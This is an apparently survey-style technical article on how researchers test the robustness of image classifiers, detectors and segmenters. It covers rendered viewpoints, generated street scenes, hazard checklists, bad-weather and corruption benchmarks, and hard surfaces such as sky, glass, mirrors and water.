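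Similar accuracy doesn't mean similar errors. To compare errors, the team calculated how often two observers were both right or both wrong on the same picture (c_obs), and how often this would happen by chance (c_exp). If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of the pictures by chance. If they agree on 76%, κ is 0.08/0.32 = 0.25, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means they make errors on exactly the same pictures. Even people with limited time made different mistakes from the networks, so hurried human viewing is not a good model of what a network does.

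### Combining viewpoint with other conditions

A network may handle an unusual angle and a busy background separately but fail when they occur together. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a program for testing such combinations. The user supplies objects and surroundings and lists what may vary, such as rotation, zoom or lighting. The user also chooses a search policy, such as a grid that tries every combination of a set of values. The program renders the scenes, runs the model on them and shows which conditions lowered its accuracy. 3DB also works with detectors, but the published experiments mostly tested ResNet-18, a small classifier.

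ResNet-18 usually recognised an orange at twice the normal zoom, but failed against one sunlit mountain landscape. Tests that varied only zoom or only background would have missed this. However, the number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. Six conditions with ten values each require a million renders. At 15 seconds per render, the time Leclerc and colleagues needed for a detailed room, one processor core would take 174 days.

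The program can also show which visible parts of an object are associated with errors. ResNet-18 did worse on a coffee mug when the camera could see inside it. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they filled the rendered mug with various mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The predicted label stayed the same across all the mixtures at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. The model's errors at high camera angles were therefore at least partly due to the mug being empty.

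In 408 surroundings, ResNet-18 recognised the mug best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, even though mugs are more common there. Accuracy was lower when the background had more edges, so clutter seems to have mattered more than whether the place suited the object. For the cow on the beach, the unfamiliar place seemed to be the problem.

Rendering, unlike style transfer, can change an object's texture without affecting the background. Leclerc and colleagues rendered objects with animal-skin textures. ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures it had previously classified correctly fell by 90 to 95%, and its answers usually matched the skin better than the shape.

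### Viewpoints learned from photographs

Good meshes are expensive to make. Dong and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, instead used neural radiance fields, which are networks trained on photographs of an object from many sides. As *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) explains, such a network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To calculate a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours of points along it:

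C = Σ T_m α_m c_m

Here c_m is the colour at point *m*, α_m is the share of light that the material there blocks, and T_m is the share that gets past all the points in front of *m*. If the first point blocks 20% of the light and the second blocks 90%, their colours have weights of 0.20 and 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

A viewpoint that causes errors matters little if moving the camera slightly removes them. *ViewFool* therefore searches for a region of viewpoints that cause errors. It represents the region as a bell-shaped probability distribution and adjusts the distribution so that viewpoints drawn from it cause more errors. An additional term rewards a wide spread, which keeps the search from settling on one point. The method needs only the model's outputs.

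An object may have several separate regions of bad viewpoints, such as one from above and one from behind. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that a single bell curve can't describe these regions well, and introduces GMVFool, which uses a mixture of several bell curves for each object.

### Generated street scenes

Both meshes and radiance fields require work on each object. Researchers at Bosch and the University of Tübingen used image generators instead, which can produce new cars from text and a photograph. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, found that a single generator didn't reliably follow instructions about angle and colour. They therefore divided the work among several models:

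1. A segmentation model cuts a car out of a real photograph taken from the side.
2. A generator keeps the outlines of the car and repaints it in a chosen colour.
3. Another generator, Zero-1-to-3, predicts what the car would look like after a given rotation.
4. The program shrinks the car and moves it to a chosen position.
5. The program adds a plain background, or a further generator paints a scene around the car from a text description.

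The models take about 50 seconds in total to make each picture with a painted background. Because image generators start from random noise, Boreiko and colleagues made 16 versions of each combination from different starting values, called seeds. They looked for systematic errors, or blind spots for particular combinations of attributes. They reported combinations on which one detector failed in most or all versions and other detectors did much better, but set no fixed threshold.

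On a grey background, a newer version of Faster R-CNN labelled sports cars as aeroplanes when the cars were at −50° and a sixth of their original size. It failed on every version of the picture, while a newer version of RetinaNet failed on 4%. With a painted background, the detector FCOS labelled a purple coupe on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 versions of the picture. Turning the car by 10° corrected all 16. RetinaNet failed on a quarter of the original pictures and Faster R-CNN on none.

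Boreiko and colleagues argue that the generator can't be the cause when only one detector fails. That rules out pictures that don't look like cars at all, but a subtle flaw may affect one detector more than another. In the tests with painted backgrounds, all 16 versions also used the same picture of the car, so any flaw in it would appear in every version.

### Two cars on the same road

A picture with a single car in the middle can't show what happens when one vehicle hides another. The team's next pipeline, BEV2EGO (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024, *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*), starts with a map of a crossroads seen from above. The program places cars on the map and calculates each one's position and size in the view of a street-level camera. It also corrects the angle, because a car to the left or right of the camera shows a different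 side. SCROD supplies the cars, and a generator fills in the rest of the scene, following an outline of the road so that cars don't end up in trees or on the sea.

The attributes include each car's position, angle, type, colour and size, the background, and the image resolution. Even with one car in a fixed position, the listed values allow 219,450 combinations. Boreiko and colleagues sampled 1,200 scenes with two cars close together and made nine versions of each.

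They define a systematic error as a scene on which a detector does badly across the versions. For each version, the program takes the highest confidence for "car" among the boxes that fit the target car. The error score is 1 minus the median of the nine values. If the confidences are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the median is 0.1 and the error score is 0.9. The median keeps a few odd pictures from deciding the result. These are the average error scores, multiplied by 100, at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

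| Detector | AP on COCO | Error score, two cars | Error score, three cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, newer version | 46.7 | 11.2 | 16.1 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 17.6 | 23.4 |
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 | 31.7 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 | 41.7 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 | 53.1 |

YOLOv5x6 had the highest AP on COCO but a much worse error score than Faster R-CNN. Boreiko and colleagues take this as a reason to test weak groups as well as averages. But their score, unlike AP, depends on the confidence values themselves, so a detector that gives lower confidences to all its boxes gets a worse score without missing any more cars. The score also doesn't count false alarms. For these reasons, part of the change in ranking may come from how the score is calculated.

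In the two-car scenes, sports cars were the hardest type for four of these five detectors. In one snowy scene, YOLOv5x6 labelled a partly hidden sports car as a boat, while RT-DETR-L recognised it. Faster R-CNN also labelled a black sports car behind a green SUV as a boat, and changing the black car's colour corrected the error. Colour also seemed to matter on average, as YOLOv5x6's error score was 43.0 for white sedans and 16.9 for blue ones. But the 1,200 scenes covered 55 combinations of type and colour, so the score for each combination is based on only a few dozen scenes.

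### Checking the failures against photographs

The most direct way to check whether a failure on a rendered scene also occurs in real images is to rebuild the scene with real objects, photograph it from the same viewpoint and run the same model on the photograph. Researchers should also rebuild scenes on which the model succeeded. Otherwise, if the model fails on nearly every photograph, every rendered failure will seem to be confirmed.

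Leclerc and colleagues tested whether failures on renders predict failures on photographs, using a real room for which they had a detailed digital copy. For each object, they chose five renders that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. They then arranged the real object to match each render, using a phone app that overlaid the render on the camera's view, and photographed it. The model was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Since half of the renders were failures, unrelated results would have agreed in 50% of cases, so the renders did predict real failures. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to reproduce. The experiment covered only one room and one classifier, and the team had matched the room's materials and lighting with unusual care.

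Alcorn and colleagues made renders to match photographs. Inception-v3's top label was the same for the photograph and the render in 71.4% of 56 pairs. They also collected 150 photographs that the network had misclassified. When the photograph showed an unusual view, the network misclassified 98.3% of the matching renders too, but it also misclassified about 97% of random poses, so this is not strong evidence that the renders reproduce failures on real photographs. When the photograph looked ordinary, the network classified about 45% of the renders correctly, so the renders were sometimes easier than the real scenes.

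Boreiko and colleagues had no photographs that matched their generated streets, so they cut two cars out of real photographs and slid one in front of the other to make 600 test pictures. They then compared the effect of this overlap with its effect in generated side views. The rankings of the main detectors in the two sets had an average correlation of 0.91, where 1 means identical rankings. Including all the detectors lowered the correlation to 0.66. This supports using generated scenes to compare detectors on partly hidden cars, but the test pictures were composites, and the test didn't cover unusual angles or individual errors. The SCROD study made no comparison with photographs, so it is still unknown whether FCOS would mistake a real purple coupe for a suitcase.

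## Test sets for bad weather, odd photographs and moved cameras

Rendering lets researchers control what changes in a scene, but they still have to check the failures against real photographs. They can instead start with real photographs that differ from the training pictures in a known way, such as the weather or the camera's position. They label these photographs and compare the model's score on them with its score on photographs similar to the training pictures.

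Researchers report the drop in score in points or as a ratio, and the two measures can rank models differently. A segmenter that falls from 80 to 40 mean IoU loses 40 points and keeps 50% of its score. One that falls from 50 to 20 loses 30 points but keeps only 40%.

### A checklist borrowed from chemical plants

A test set covers only the difficulties its builders think of. To find such difficulties systematically, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) adapted the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in *CV-HAZOP*. Murschitz (2018) notes in *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* that engineers use HAZOP to find vulnerabilities in the chemical industry. They list the parts of a system and the parameters that describe each part. They then combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" or "other than", and ask what each combination could mean and what harm it could do.

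The team described a vision system as a path taken by light. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets one or more objects and enters a camera, whose electronics turn it into data for an algorithm. They divided this path into seven parts with 52 parameters. With 17 guide words, that makes 884 combinations. Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings, and after a year of work the experts had 947 entries. These are three of them, slightly reworded:

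| Part and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source: intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Too much light in the scene | Overexposure of lit objects |
| Object: texture | No | The object has no texture | The object looks uniform | No reliable matches between two images |
| Lens: aperture | Where else | Reflections inside the lens project the outline of the aperture | A ghost image appears in the picture | The algorithm mistakes the ghost for an object |

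The second entry covers the blank wall. This hazard matters most in stereo vision, which calculates distance by finding the same point in pictures from two cameras. The team used stereo vision to test the list. Six experts judged 289 of the entries relevant and looked for them in three standard test sets. KITTI contained the most, but only 76, or 26%.

The experts also outlined the areas where hazards appeared, and the team ran six stereo programs on the pictures. In the two indoor test sets, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.15 to 1.97 times the rate for the whole picture. Boxes of similar size at random positions had roughly the same error rate as the whole picture, so the hazards explained the higher error rate better than the size of the areas did.

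The results for KITTI were erratic. Its ground truth comes from a laser scanner, and reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials disturb the scanner as well as the cameras. The scanner supplied distances for 45.7% of the pixels overall but only 37.4% inside the outlines. A test set can therefore lack ground truth where errors are most likely.

### From the checklist to street scenes

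In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) turned the checklist into a test set for street-scene segmenters. They kept the entries that can affect a single picture and grouped them into ten hazards, including blur, overexposure, a covered road surface and a dirty windscreen. They chose frames from dashboard-camera videos on YouTube, aiming for a mix of countries, seasons and road types. They rated each hazard in each frame as absent, low or high. The benchmark had 141 ordinary frames.

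A segmenter trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities, scored 63.8 mean IoU on Cityscapes and 15.4 on WildDash. The same network scored 27.4 on WildDash when trained on about as many pictures from Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection. Training on six times as many Mapillary pictures raised the score only to 29.8, so variety helped far more than quantity.

To measure the impact of one hazard, the team compared frames with different ratings for it:

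impact = 1 − min(score at low, score at high) / max(score at none, score at low)

The "low" frames appear on both sides because they are borderline. For overexposure, the scores were 32.2 for unaffected frames, 23.5 for low and 17.0 for high, so the impact is 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47, a 47% loss.

With 141 frames, some of these groups are very small. The segmenter even scored slightly higher on severely blurred frames (32.8) than on sharp ones (31.0), which is unlikely to be a real benefit of blur. A successor, WildDash2, has 5,032 scenes. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) repeated the measurement on it with tests of statistical significance. The paper's score, panoptic quality, also depends on whether the model separates individual vehicles and people.

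| Hazard | Loss on WildDash | Loss on WildDash2, trained on Mapillary | Loss on WildDash2, trained on Mapillary and WildDash2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered or altered road surface | 17% | 47% | 21% |
| Fog, rain or snow in the air | 3% | 30% | 15% |
| Dirt, drops or reflections on the windscreen | 12% | 29% | 26% |
| Underexposure | 34% | 28% | 11% |
| Blur | 8% | 23% | 16% |
| Overexposure | 47% | 16% | 7% |

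Overexposure fell from the most harmful hazard to the sixth most harmful. The change of model and score may explain some of this, but chance probably had a large effect on the earlier ranking. For the model trained only on Mapillary, seven of the ten hazards had a statistically significant effect. Adding WildDash2 pictures to the training set reduced the harm from most hazards, but hardly helped with the windscreen hazard.

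WildDash also has 15 negative tests, which are pictures outside the segmenter's task, such as a close-up of a white wall, an aquarium and an upside-down street. A good segmenter would mark as invalid anything it can't identify, or at least report low confidence. In the upside-down street, the road is at the top, where sky usually appears, and the best of the three models labelled that area partly as road and partly as sky. Image noise and fine texture strongly influenced the labels on abstract pictures, such as the white wall. The model reported lower confidence on pictures outside its task, which a system could use as a warning.

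### Damaging photographs on purpose

A method that takes less work is to corrupt photographs that already have labels. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to the test images of Pascal VOC, COCO and Cityscapes. The corruptions are grouped into noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital effects. Each has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 corrupted versions. Developers may not use the corruptions in training, because the test is meant to measure how well a detector works on corruptions it hasn't seen.

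The main score, mean performance under corruption (mPC), is the average over all kinds and severities. If P_c,s is the detector's score on corruption *c* at severity *s*, then:

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P_c,s

Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides this by the score on clean images:

rPC = mPC / P_clean

A standard Faster R-CNN scored 36.3 AP on clean COCO images and averaged 18.2 on the damaged ones, so its relative performance under corruption (rPC) was 18.2/36.3, or about 50%. On Cityscapes, where many objects are small, the same design fell from 36.4 to 12.2, an rPC of about a third.

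The ratio needs careful reading, as these COCO results show:

| Detector | Clean AP | AP under corruption | Points lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN with a larger feature network | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 57% |
| Cascade R-CNN, with a more elaborate head | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN trained on repainted pictures | 21.5 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 66% |
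| Faster R-CNN trained on ordinary and repainted pictures | 34.6 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 59% |

The larger feature network lost about as many points as the standard one, and its ratio is higher because it started from a higher score. The detector trained only on repainted pictures, which Michaelis and colleagues made with style transfer, has the best ratio in the table but the worst score on both clean and corrupted images, so the ratio alone is not a sound basis for choosing a detector. Training on both ordinary and repainted pictures raised the score on corrupted images by 2.2 points and lowered it on clean images by 1.7 points.

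The amount of change in the pixel values is a poor guide to how much the detector's performance suffers. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole picture but leave local structure intact, and the detector still performed fairly well on them. Impulse noise was much more damaging, although it alters only a few pixels.

Michaelis and colleagues then tested whether the results carry over to real conditions, using photographs from the driving dataset BDD100K. A detector trained on clear-weather pictures scored 27.8 AP in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Another, trained on daytime pictures, scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. The small drop in rain is only weak evidence that the detector handles rain well, because many of the "rainy" photographs show only a wet road.

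Adding repainted pictures to the training set improved scores in rain, in snow and at night, but by one point at most. In dense simulated fog, it raised AP from 18.7 to 26.2. The team concludes that performance on artificial corruptions predicts performance on natural ones. The scores did improve on both, which supports that conclusion, but the gains on real photographs were so small that a good corruption score is weak evidence of good performance in real weather.

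### Real fog, night, rain and snow

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland with a camera and recorded fog, night, rain and snow separately. They kept only the stretches where the condition was intense and selected about 1,000 pictures of each condition, 4,006 in total. They also drove every route again by day in clear weather and used GPS to match each picture with a clear one of the same place.

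Annotators labelled each bad-weather picture in two stages. They first labelled it alone, leaving out anything uncertain, then used the clear picture and the original video to fill in and correct the labels. If a snowy patch was unreadable but the clear picture showed tarmac, they could label it as road. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per picture. The dataset also records which pixels changed between the two stages, and so which parts of the scene people couldn't identify with certainty from the bad-weather picture alone.

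HRNet, a leading CNN segmenter of the time, scored 80.4 mean IoU on Cityscapes. The scores on ACDC depended heavily on what the network had learned from:

| Condition | HRNet trained on Cityscapes | HRNet trained on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38.4 | 74.7 |
| Night | 20.6 | 65.3 |
| Rain | 44.8 | 77.7 |
| Snow | 35.1 | 76.3 |
| All | 35.3 | 75.0 |

The second column shows that most of the loss was avoidable. The pictures contained enough information, but the Cityscapes network had not learned to use it. Night is a partial exception, since it remained the hardest condition even after training. A network trained on both datasets together scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so adding bad weather to the training data did not reduce accuracy in good weather.

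Cityscapes scores were also a poor predictor of which network would do best on ACDC. When both were trained on Cityscapes, RefineNet, an older design, scored 43.7 on ACDC, against 35.3 for HRNet. After training on ACDC, HRNet led by 75.0 to 65.3. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that HRNet has enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes.

Separate copies of a third network, DeepLabv3+, were trained on each condition and scored by class. Road and pavement had their lowest scores in snow, probably because snow makes the two look alike. People were hardest to label in fog, with an IoU of 53.5 compared with 78.2 in snow. Fog lowers contrast, and distant people already cover few pixels. Buildings, vegetation, traffic signs and sky had their lowest scores at night, when they are dark or poorly lit.

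The networks' confidence values were also a poor guide to which parts of an image were unreadable. They were tested with a score that rewards low confidence on the pixels people found unreadable and high confidence elsewhere. DeepLabv3+ scored 67.8 with its own confidence values, less than the 70.0 it scored with full confidence everywhere. With a perfect map of the unreadable areas, it would have scored 73.3. All these networks date from 2021 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current segmenters perform.

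### How much of the drop is the weather?

HRNet's score fell from 80.4 on Cityscapes to 35.3 on ACDC, but bad weather may not explain the whole drop, because the Cityscapes pictures also come from other streets and a different camera. Scoring HRNet on matching clear-weather pictures would control for those differences. However, ACDC originally had labels only for its bad-weather pictures, as *BTSeg* (2023) notes, so its first tests couldn't separate the effect of weather from that of the other changes.

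In another of the team's experiments, DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes scored 25.0 on the night pictures. A copy trained only on ACDC's rain pictures, all taken by day, scored 46.0 at night, and a copy trained on the night pictures scored 59.2. Training on the rain pictures thus produced more than half of the improvement that training on the night pictures did. Some of that gain may be due to the familiar camera and Swiss roads, and some to practice with murky images in general. Either way, darkness alone is unlikely to explain all of the original loss.

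Separating the conditions has a drawback too, since a driver may meet rain and darkness together. *BTSeg* describes another test set, ACG, which includes such combinations and contains 922 pictures from WildDash2 and three other collections.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to stop networks from benefiting from habits in how people take pictures, such as photographing a chair upright in a dining room. They crowdsourced photographs in which the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint were chosen at random. According to Codesota's *ObjectNet* page, the collection has about 50,000 images in 313 classes, about 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. It has no training set. The researchers, whom TechTalks quotes in *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019), argue that collecting training and test pictures separately may keep large models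 from exploiting correlations that people can't see.

ObjectNet's photographs show objects against randomly chosen backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. Recognition networks did 40 to 45% worse on it than on other benchmarks. Because the random choices break the usual link between an object and its surroundings, the drop is good evidence that the networks had relied on how objects typically appear in pictures. It doesn't show how much each of the three changes contributed, because all three vary at once.

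Researchers also dispute how much of the drop comes from scoring. A classifier labels the whole photograph, but a photograph taken in a home usually shows several things. If the intended object is a mug and the network answers "table", the answer counts as wrong even if the mug is on a table. Detectors avoid this problem because they report each object separately, yet the Faster R-CNN that Miller and colleagues tested still missed a much larger share of the objects in ObjectNet than in COCO. Scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, although the two datasets also differ in their classes.

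COCO-O (Mao et al., 2023) extends the approach to detectors. Its images show COCO's classes in bad weather and in unfamiliar forms such as paintings, cartoons and sketches. Faster R-CNN lost more than half of its AP on them. A drawing of a dog differs from a photograph in texture, colour and outline, so here too the drop shows that the detector has a weakness but not which cue failed.

### Cameras that face another way

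Moving the camera changes the shape and position of everything in the picture, even on a familiar street. *Adapting Semantic Segmentation Models for Changes in Illumination and Camera Perspective* (Zhou, Zyner and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem on an electric car in Sydney with three wide-angle cameras, one facing forwards and the others turned 40 degrees to the left and right. The segmenter was trained on Cityscapes and then on about 170 local pictures, most of them taken in cloudy weather with a single forward-facing camera.

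In the side pictures, the segmenter often mislabelled the nearest parts of parked cars, which a wide-angle side view stretches towards the edge of the frame. In strong sun, it also mislabelled overexposed trees and patches of road in deep shadow.

The team didn't want to label hundreds of new pictures, so they distorted the old ones. To imitate the left camera, they stretched the left side of each training picture by moving its two left corners apart. The mapping from old to new positions has eight unknown numbers. Each corner gives two equations, one for its horizontal position and one for its vertical, so the four corners determine the mapping exactly.

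Training on the skewed pictures raised mean IoU by 5.7 points for the left camera and 3.6 for the right, but made little difference for the front one. Skew angles between 20 and 50 degrees generally worked best, since smaller angles changed the picture too little and larger ones stretched objects more than a real camera would. Vehicles in the left camera's pictures became about as easy to label as those in the front camera's. The benefit on the right was less clear, possibly because Australians drive on the left, so cars parked on the right are farther away and less distorted.

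To vary the lighting, Zhou and colleagues raised each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/γ. With γ = 0.5, a brightness of 0.25 becomes 0.06, as in deep shadow. With γ = 2.5, it becomes 0.57, which imitates overexposure. They drew γ at random for each picture and tried ten ranges of different widths. The best range raised mean IoU on the front camera from 42.2 to 45.6, but the next wider one gave only 42.3. With just 40 test pictures per camera, these differences are probably partly chance, and the gains from skewing may be too.

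Kumar and colleagues tested a detector in a simulator and found that it performed much worse when the camera was mounted higher, as on a lorry or a bus. Skewing a picture sideways wouldn't imitate this change, because a higher camera captures more of the tops of obstacles and of what lies behind them.

Panoramic images also stretch objects above and below the horizon. The usual method of flattening a 360-degree view gives each degree of horizontal turn the same width at every height in the picture. A full circle around the camera at an angle φ above or below the horizon is only cos φ times as long as the circle at the horizon, but it fills the same width. Objects there therefore appear at 1/cos φ times their correct width, which is double at 60 degrees.

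Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Behind Every Domain There is a Shift*, found that a standard transformer segmenter became less accurate as the field of view widened. Its fixed square patches fit the distorted shapes in wide images badly. The team built a version that learns to shift the sampling points within each patch to follow the distortion. Trained only on ordinary Cityscapes images, it scored 49.9 mean IoU on the DensePASS street panoramas, compared with about 39 for the baseline. Also training it on unlabeled panoramas raised its score to 59.4.

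## Test sets for glass, water, sky and unknown obstacles

Some surfaces cause errors even in good weather with an ordinary camera, because they have few visual features of their own or look like something else. An overcast sky can look like snow, a clean pane of glass shows whatever is behind it, and calm water reflects the shore. Researchers have built separate test sets for these surfaces and for objects outside a segmenter's classes.

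### Sky and land

A program can work out where a mountain photograph was taken by matching its skyline with skylines calculated from terrain maps. *Geometric Deep Learning for Camera Pose Prediction, Registration, Depth Estimation* (Kang, 2025) uses the skyline and the ground plane to estimate how a drone's camera is tilted. Suppose a segmenter mistakes a cloud bank for a ridge and places the skyline 40 pixels too high at one side of a 1,000-pixel-wide picture. If the skyline is correct at the other side, a program that fits a straight line through both ends will misjudge the sideways tilt by 2.3 degrees.

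Clouds can have the grey texture and jagged outline of a ridge. Overexposure turns both snow and cloud white, and a small filter in the middle of a blank patch covers no detail that could distinguish them. A lake can reflect the sky, so that what looks like sky also appears below the skyline.

In *Comparison of Semantic Segmentation Approaches for Horizon/Sky Line Detection*, Ahmad, Campr and colleagues (2018) tested several methods on 2,895 mountain photographs. They obtained the ground truth by rendering each view from a terrain map. For each method, they measured the share of pixels with the right label and the average vertical distance between the detected skyline and the true one. The table shows both measures before and after a clean-up step.

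| Method | Correct pixels | Skyline error | Correct pixels after clean-up | Skyline error after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN trained on Pascal scenes | 90.8% | 29.9 px | 95.5% | 32.2 px |
| FCN trained on SIFT Flow scenes | 94.4% | 37.9 px | 95.6% | 31.4 px |
| The same, trained further on mountain photographs | 93.8% | 61.5 px | 94.9% | 37.9 px |
| ALE | 94.3% | 44.7 px | 94.1% | 44.0 px |
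| SegNet | 82.9% | 90.4 px | 84.4% | 114.9 px |

FCN and SegNet are early CNN segmenters. ALE is an older method that searches for the best boundary between sky and land across the columns of the image, so it seldom leaves stray patches.

The first FCN had the smallest skyline error of these five but only the fourth-highest accuracy, because it also labelled patches inside the mountains as sky. The two measures would agree if all the wrong pixels lay between the detected skyline and the true one. A skyline error of 35 pixels in a photograph 700 pixels high would then mean that 5% of the pixels were wrong. The clean-up step removes small patches of land from the sky, then labels everything below the first land pixel in each column as land. This raised the FCN's accuracy by 4.7 points without improving its skyline.

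The clean-up rule would also correct a lake that the segmenter had labelled sky, but not a cloud that the segmenter had joined to a ridge. In that case, it would turn any sky between the top of the cloud and the ridge into land.

The most accurate network before clean-up had an average skyline error of 37.9 pixels with a standard deviation of 67.6, which suggests that it did fairly well on most photographs and very badly on some. Ahmad and colleagues did not sort the errors by cause, so their figures don't show how many came from cloud, overexposure or reflections. Newer segmenters may do much better.

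### A segmenter that labelled the sky as road

A segmenter can also confuse two classes that look quite different if one of them is missing from its training labels. Vobecky, Hurych and colleagues (2022), in *Drive&Segment*, trained a street-scene segmenter without any human labels. They used recordings from cars with cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Their method has five steps:

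1. A program divides the lidar points into separate objects and the ground.
2. It projects these groups onto the camera picture, and marks pixels without a valid lidar measurement as "ignore".
3. A network describes the appearance of each group, and the program sorts the descriptions into 30 clusters, which serve as provisional classes.
4. A first segmenter, the teacher, learns from the labelled pixels only and then labels every pixel in the training pictures. Where a lidar group covers several pixels, the program gives them all the teacher's most common label.
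5. A second segmenter, the student, learns from these complete labels.

Laser pulses aimed at the sky never come back, so the sky had no labels in the first three steps. Training didn't penalise the teacher for anything it predicted there, and the teacher labelled the sky as road, the most common label. The student then learned this error.

The provisional classes have no names, so the team matched them to the 19 Cityscapes classes using the pairing with the best overall fit. Depending on the pairing, either the sky was labeled as road or the road as sky. The next table compares the method with PiCIE, which learns from images alone. Both used the same network design and training images from the same driving dataset.

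| Class | IoU with lidar labels | IoU with PiCIE |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 72.7 | 58.5 |
| Person | 40.0 | 3.1 |
| Pavement | 7.0 | 13.8 |
| Sky | 6.0 | 55.8 |
| Mean of 19 classes | 19.5 | 13.7 |

PiCIE's much better result on sky is good evidence that the lidar labels caused the failure, though the two methods also differ in other ways. The program also groups all flat ground together, which is why pavement scored badly. Even so, the lidar method had the higher mean. If its IoU for sky had matched PiCIE's, the mean would have risen by only 2.6 points, so the mean alone gives little sign that the model fails on nearly all of the sky. A transformer version raised the mean to 21.8, but its IoU for sky was only 3.7.

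Vobecky and colleagues suggest adding regions found in the camera picture to those found by lidar. Their program also marks reflective surfaces as "ignore", because lidar may not get a valid measurement from them. Labels made from lidar can therefore omit glass and mirrors, which are also hard to recognise in a photograph.

### Glass and mirrors

A brick wall looks like brick wherever it stands, but clear glass has almost no colour or texture of its own. Each face of a pane reflects about 4% of the light that hits it head-on, and most of the rest passes through. If B is the brightness of the scene behind the pane and R is the brightness of the scene in front of it, the camera records roughly:

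L = 0.92B + 0.08R

When both scenes have a brightness of 100, the result is also 100, the same as with no glass. For a shop window in the evening, with a dark room behind it (B = 5) and a bright street in front (R = 200), the result is 4.6 + 16 = 20.6, and more than three-quarters of that light is reflected. The same window can therefore look like an opening by day and a dim mirror at night. A real mirror reflects nearly all the light, so its appearance depends almost entirely on what is in front of it.

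A segmenter has to find glass and mirrors from indirect evidence, such as a frame, a highlight, a faint double image or a line of floor tiles that breaks off where a mirror begins. A clean, frameless glass door may offer almost none of this evidence, and a robot that mistakes it for an open doorway will drive into it. A robot facing a mirror may detect free floor or a person where there is only a wall.

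Yang, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Where Is My Mirror?*, collected 4,018 photographs of mirrors and outlined each mirror. PSPNet, a general-purpose segmenter, reached an IoU of about 63% after training on these photographs. The team's own network, which looks for places where the picture's content changes abruptly, reached about 79%. In *Don't Hit Me!* (2020), largely the same group did the same for glass with 3,916 photographs. PSPNet scored about 84% and the group's specialised network about 88%. The higher scores for glass don't establish that it is easier to find than mirrors, because the two collections differ in other ways, such as how much of the picture the surface fills. Later networks have beaten both specialised ones.

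Both studies also report the balanced error rate, which gives the surface and the rest of the picture equal weight:

BER = 1 − ½ × (share of glass pixels found + share of other pixels correctly left out)

If glass covers 20% of a picture and a network labels no pixels as glass, it still labels 80% of the pixels correctly. Its balanced error rate is 1 − ½ × (0 + 1) = 50%, the same as for a network that labels the whole picture as glass.

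The photographs in both collections were chosen because they contain mirrors or glass, so they are a weak test of whether a network wrongly labels an open doorway as glass.

### Waterlines, reflections and glitter

Calm water mirrors the shore, and sunlit waves break the reflection into bright glints. Bovcon, Muhovič and colleagues (2021) explain in *MODS* that small uncrewed boats must navigate such water mostly with cameras, because radar and lidar are heavy and use a lot of power. One method measures depth with two cameras and looks for anything that rises above the plane of the water, so it misses swimmers and flat debris. It also fails when the water is very calm.

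Most recent systems therefore use a segmenter that labels every pixel as water, sky or obstacle. *A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles* (2020), which introduces the segmenter WaSR, describes how a boat can use these labels. The boat's software treats the largest connected area of water as navigable and takes its upper edge as the waterline. Any patch of another class inside that area becomes a possible obstacle. If the segmenter labels twelve glints of 30 pixels each as obstacles, the boat has twelve false obstacles to avoid, even though only 0.03% of the pixels in a 1,278 by 958 picture are wrong.

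WaSR was trained on MaSTr1325, a set of 1,325 images recorded from a boat in coastal waters over two years. *eWaSR* (2023), which presents a version of WaSR for small computers, explains that each image has labels for water, sky and obstacles, plus an "unknown" label for pixels to leave out.

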